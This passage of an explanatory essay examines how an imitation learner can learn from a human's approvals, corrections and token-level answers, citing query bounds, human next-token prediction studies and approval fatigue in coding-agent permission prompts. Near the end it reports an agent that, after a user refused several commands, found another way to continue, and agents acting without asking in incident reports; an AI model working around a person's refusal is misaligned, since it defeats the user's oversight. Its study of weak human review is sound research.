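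Suppose she opens 70% of her emails with "Thanks" and the rest with "Good", while the imitator uses each half the time. If she approves every draft, retraining on approved drafts keeps the imitator at 50%, and the growing data seem to confirm that rate. If she approves every "Thanks" but only 90% of drafts with "Good", the share of "Thanks" reaches her real rate of 70% after eight rounds of retraining, then keeps rising to 99.5% after 50 rounds.

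Corrected drafts carry the same risk. If the office files the corrected email as an example of her writing, 199 of its 200 tokens are the imitator's and only the "10" is hers. Even the "10" is not quite an ordinary sample, because she could see the sentences after it. If the next sentence gives a total of $900, she may have picked the number that fits.

A learner can use one kind of yes-or-no answer without a model of approval. Sekhari and colleagues study a learner that proposes an action and is told only whether it matches the expert's own choice. A yes has exactly the same effect as a sample of the expert's action, and a no multiplies each model's weight by one minus the probability it gave the proposed action. To answer this way, the representative would have to decide what to write before looking at the draft. For a whole reply, her answer would almost always be no, unless she accepted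 any draft with the same content, as the entailment test in selective generation does.

These answers are also less informative. Take the version of their problem with one step per episode, $K$ possible actions and no close calls between the expert's top two choices. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and small differences in how they define $\mathfrak{E}$, their limits on the number of queries are:

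| What the learner finds out | Limit on queries |
|---|---|
| The expert's action | $\mathrm{Reg}\,\mathfrak{E}/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Whether one guess matches it | $K\,\mathrm{Reg}^3\,\mathfrak{E}^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Whether each of two guesses matches it | $K\,\mathrm{Reg}\,\mathfrak{E}/\varepsilon^2$ |

The symbols have the same meanings as in the limit for RAVIOLI. A second guess helps because the learner can act on one guess and use the other only to explore. But with 50,000 possible tokens, even the last limit is 50,000 times the first, so a designer should ask for the word itself whenever possible.

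### The evidence in one token and in a whole reply

A 200-token sample doesn't necessarily contain more evidence than a one-token sample. We can measure the evidence by the average shift in the log ratio of two models' weights toward the right model. This average is the KL divergence between the models.

This example uses two pairs of models. Models A and B, the first pair, disagree only about the discount. The models in the second pair choose between two options at every position, and one gives the first option a probability of 55% while the other gives it 45%. The table uses the earlier assumptions about the representative's time, so a token takes her 31 seconds and a reply takes 230.

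| Where the models disagree | Evidence from one token | Evidence from one reply | Per minute, token | Per minute, reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the discount | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Slightly, at every position | 0.02 | 4.0 | 0.04 | 1.05 |

In the first case, the other 199 tokens add nothing, because both models give them the same probabilities. In the second, one token changes the ratio by a factor of only 1.2, in either direction, while a typical reply shifts it by a factor of 55 toward the right model. So single tokens are better for settling a doubt that the imitator can locate, and whole replies for learning her general style.

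The 0.50 for a whole reply assumes that she offers a discount in her reply. If she writes it from scratch, she may not offer one, which would be useful to know. Asking her only for the next token wouldn't show this, because the draft already contains the offer.

### Finishing a sentence that the imitator began

When she types "10" after "We can offer you a discount of", the imitator learns how she finishes that sentence, but not whether she would have begun it. Cohen and colleagues' minimum rule limits this problem because, as long as the true policy is in the top set, she could have written every draft she sees. Systems that use a trained network to pick out doubtful tokens, such as R2R, don't guarantee this.

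The two theorems that compare whole histories also require fairness, so they don't apply if she or the client responds differently depending on who wrote an email. For example, a client might bargain harder after learning that a program wrote the last email. Cohen and colleagues argue that it is then unclear what imitation would accomplish, since identical behavior has different effects.

Their other three theorems don't need fairness. A model on the list may use the history's record of who chose each action, so the imitator can learn how she continues its text in particular. But her answers might then differ from what she would have written alone.

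She can be unfair in this sense without caring who wrote the draft. Suppose she has already decided to offer a generous 20% discount on half of her mornings and 10% on the other half. She opens with "Great news" on 80% of the generous mornings and 20% of the others, so in her own emails "Great news" is followed by a 20% discount four times out of five. If the imitator writes "Great news" without knowing what she has decided, she will type "20" only half of the time. Her answers are honest, but they come from a different distribution because the opening no longer reflects her decision.

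An office could check for this by comparing how she finishes the imitator's openings with how she finished her own emails that began the same way. Asking her for whole replies would prevent the problem within an email, but it could still arise across a correspondence, because she would be replying to a client whose expectations the imitator had already shaped.

### Answering one token at a time

People are poor at predicting tokens. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people read text from web pages and guess each next token. After each guess, they saw the right answer. People were right in 29% of 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26%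 and 32%.

Some of the difficulty may come from the tokens themselves. The gap between people and models narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole-word tokens, which made up 62% of the total. They note that this also removes many rare names, where models' knowledge gives them an advantage over people. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) likewise warns that models' greater general knowledge may confound the comparison.

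These players were predicting what strangers had written, but the representative would be writing her own email. Whatever she types is a valid sample of her writing, even if she couldn't have predicted it an hour earlier. She doesn't need to know her own probabilities either, and the woman at the travel agency in Cohen and colleagues' simulation couldn't have written hers down.

The results would matter more if a colleague answered for the representative while she was on holiday, because the colleague would be predicting her answer. The representative is in a similar position if the draft has begun a sentence she would never have started and she has to guess how it was meant to end.

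Asking her for probabilities would also be difficult. In a second experiment, 54 people saw two possible next tokens, the real one and one from a language model, and estimated the chance that the first one shown was real. A player who thought the model wrote exactly like a person would have had good reason to answer 50% every time, whatever she believed about the text. Shlegeris and colleagues had to design a scoring rule that rewarded players for reporting what they thought a person would write. Even then, they could only estimate the players' overall performance indirectly, and it was worse than that of small language models.

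Awkward token boundaries are easier to handle. The representative can type as much as she likes, and the system can convert her text to tokens and keep only the first. But the rest of her text is evidence too, and she has already typed it. A system that used all of it would in practice be asking for phrases rather than single tokens.

### When the demonstrator often picks the wrong action

Records of the demonstrator at work are also samples, and the office may already have plenty of them, but they can be a very inefficient way to learn what she would do at her best. Sekhari and colleagues prove this by constructing a task in which a learner with only recordings of the expert needs on the order of $2^H$ of them to come within 1/8 of the target policy's performance with probability 3/4. As with RAVIOLI, the target policy always takes the expert's most likely action. The learner needs this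 many recordings even though, along the target's path, the expert's most likely action leads the next by more than 25 percentage points.

An invented maze shows how this can happen. It has 20 junctions with two turnings each, and a guide takes the correct one 65% of the time. After a wrong turning the guide cannot go back, and nothing recorded from then on helps the learner with the rest of the route. Only about one recording in 3,600 reaches the last junction. If the learner needs 100 examples to be confident which turning the guide prefers there, it needs about 360,000 recordings. A learner that can ask the guide walks to each junction itself and gets 100 answers there, or 2,000 in total.

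For a task like the one in the proof, the general bound for RAVIOLI implies that the number of episodes needs to grow only as about $H^3$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof assumes realizability and that the learner can start a new episode after going wrong.

The result also depends on the imitator aiming to do better than the expert usually does. An imitator in the strict sense only has to make mistakes as often as the expert. Foster and colleagues' bound for log loss implies that a number of recordings growing roughly as $H^2$ would be enough for that, even with $2^H$ candidate models at each step. So the exponential gap is a reason to request labels when the office wants the representative's most common choice at every point, but not when it wants emails like the ones she actually sends.

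Sekhari and colleagues note that no such large gap exists if the expert always gives her best action. In the maze, a guide who named the turning she thought was right would need to answer only once per junction, which would reduce the work from 2,000 answers to 20.

### Approving the same kind of request again and again

Another problem with verdicts is that people may start approving without reading. The best recent evidence comes from coding agents, programs that write and run code and often ask permission before each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. This suggests that people check larger units more carefully, although most single commands are probably safe and a plan gives the user more to disagree with.

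Anthropic reports a coding study with 1,053 paid testers in which one permission request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most of the requests with that check. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose. The testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the fall.

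Even so, the figures suggest that an approval is a very weak label. If people approved every safe command and 86.4% of dangerous ones, an approval would be only 1.16 times as likely for a safe command as for a dangerous one. After 50 requests, the ratio would be about 1.05. A learner couldn't fix this by multiplying the ratios from many approvals, because the approvals may all come from the same habit of clicking "yes".

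Small units can also hide what the person is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. The representative would have the same difficulty if she approved "10" without seeing the total in the next sentence.

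Larger units don't prevent people from becoming less careful. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests, which are sets of changes to a program that a reviewer accepts or rejects together. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in reviewers' early reviews of agents' work to 36.8% in their late ones, while the reviewers put less effort into comments. The typical request didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written requests fell over the same period. The agents might have improved, but the rise remained after Yu and colleagues controlled for the date. They think habituation under a growing workload fits the evidence better than well-founded trust alone.

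*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which includes interviews with software practitioners, also attributes some repeated approvals to fatigue and pressure to deliver. It reports that one interviewee refused several requests, but the agent found another way to continue. The agent had treated each refusal as applying to a single command, when the person may have been objecting to its goal.

Some users stop approving individual actions and step in only when something looks wrong. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupt more. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes the same pattern, with some users letting the agent work for more than 40 minutes at a time. An interruption is probably a more deliberate label than an approval,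 because the user chose to give it. But a session without interruptions is evidence of approval only if the user was watching.

These studies concern verdicts on code. Requests to write may hold people's attention better, because the representative can hardly supply the "10" without reading the sentence, whereas she can approve a draft unread. If the office relies on her verdicts, it could occasionally plant an error in a draft, as Anthropic did with the dangerous command, and record how often she catches it. It could use the results to estimate the approval probabilities that the learner needs, and repeat the test at different times of day to see whether those probabilities change.
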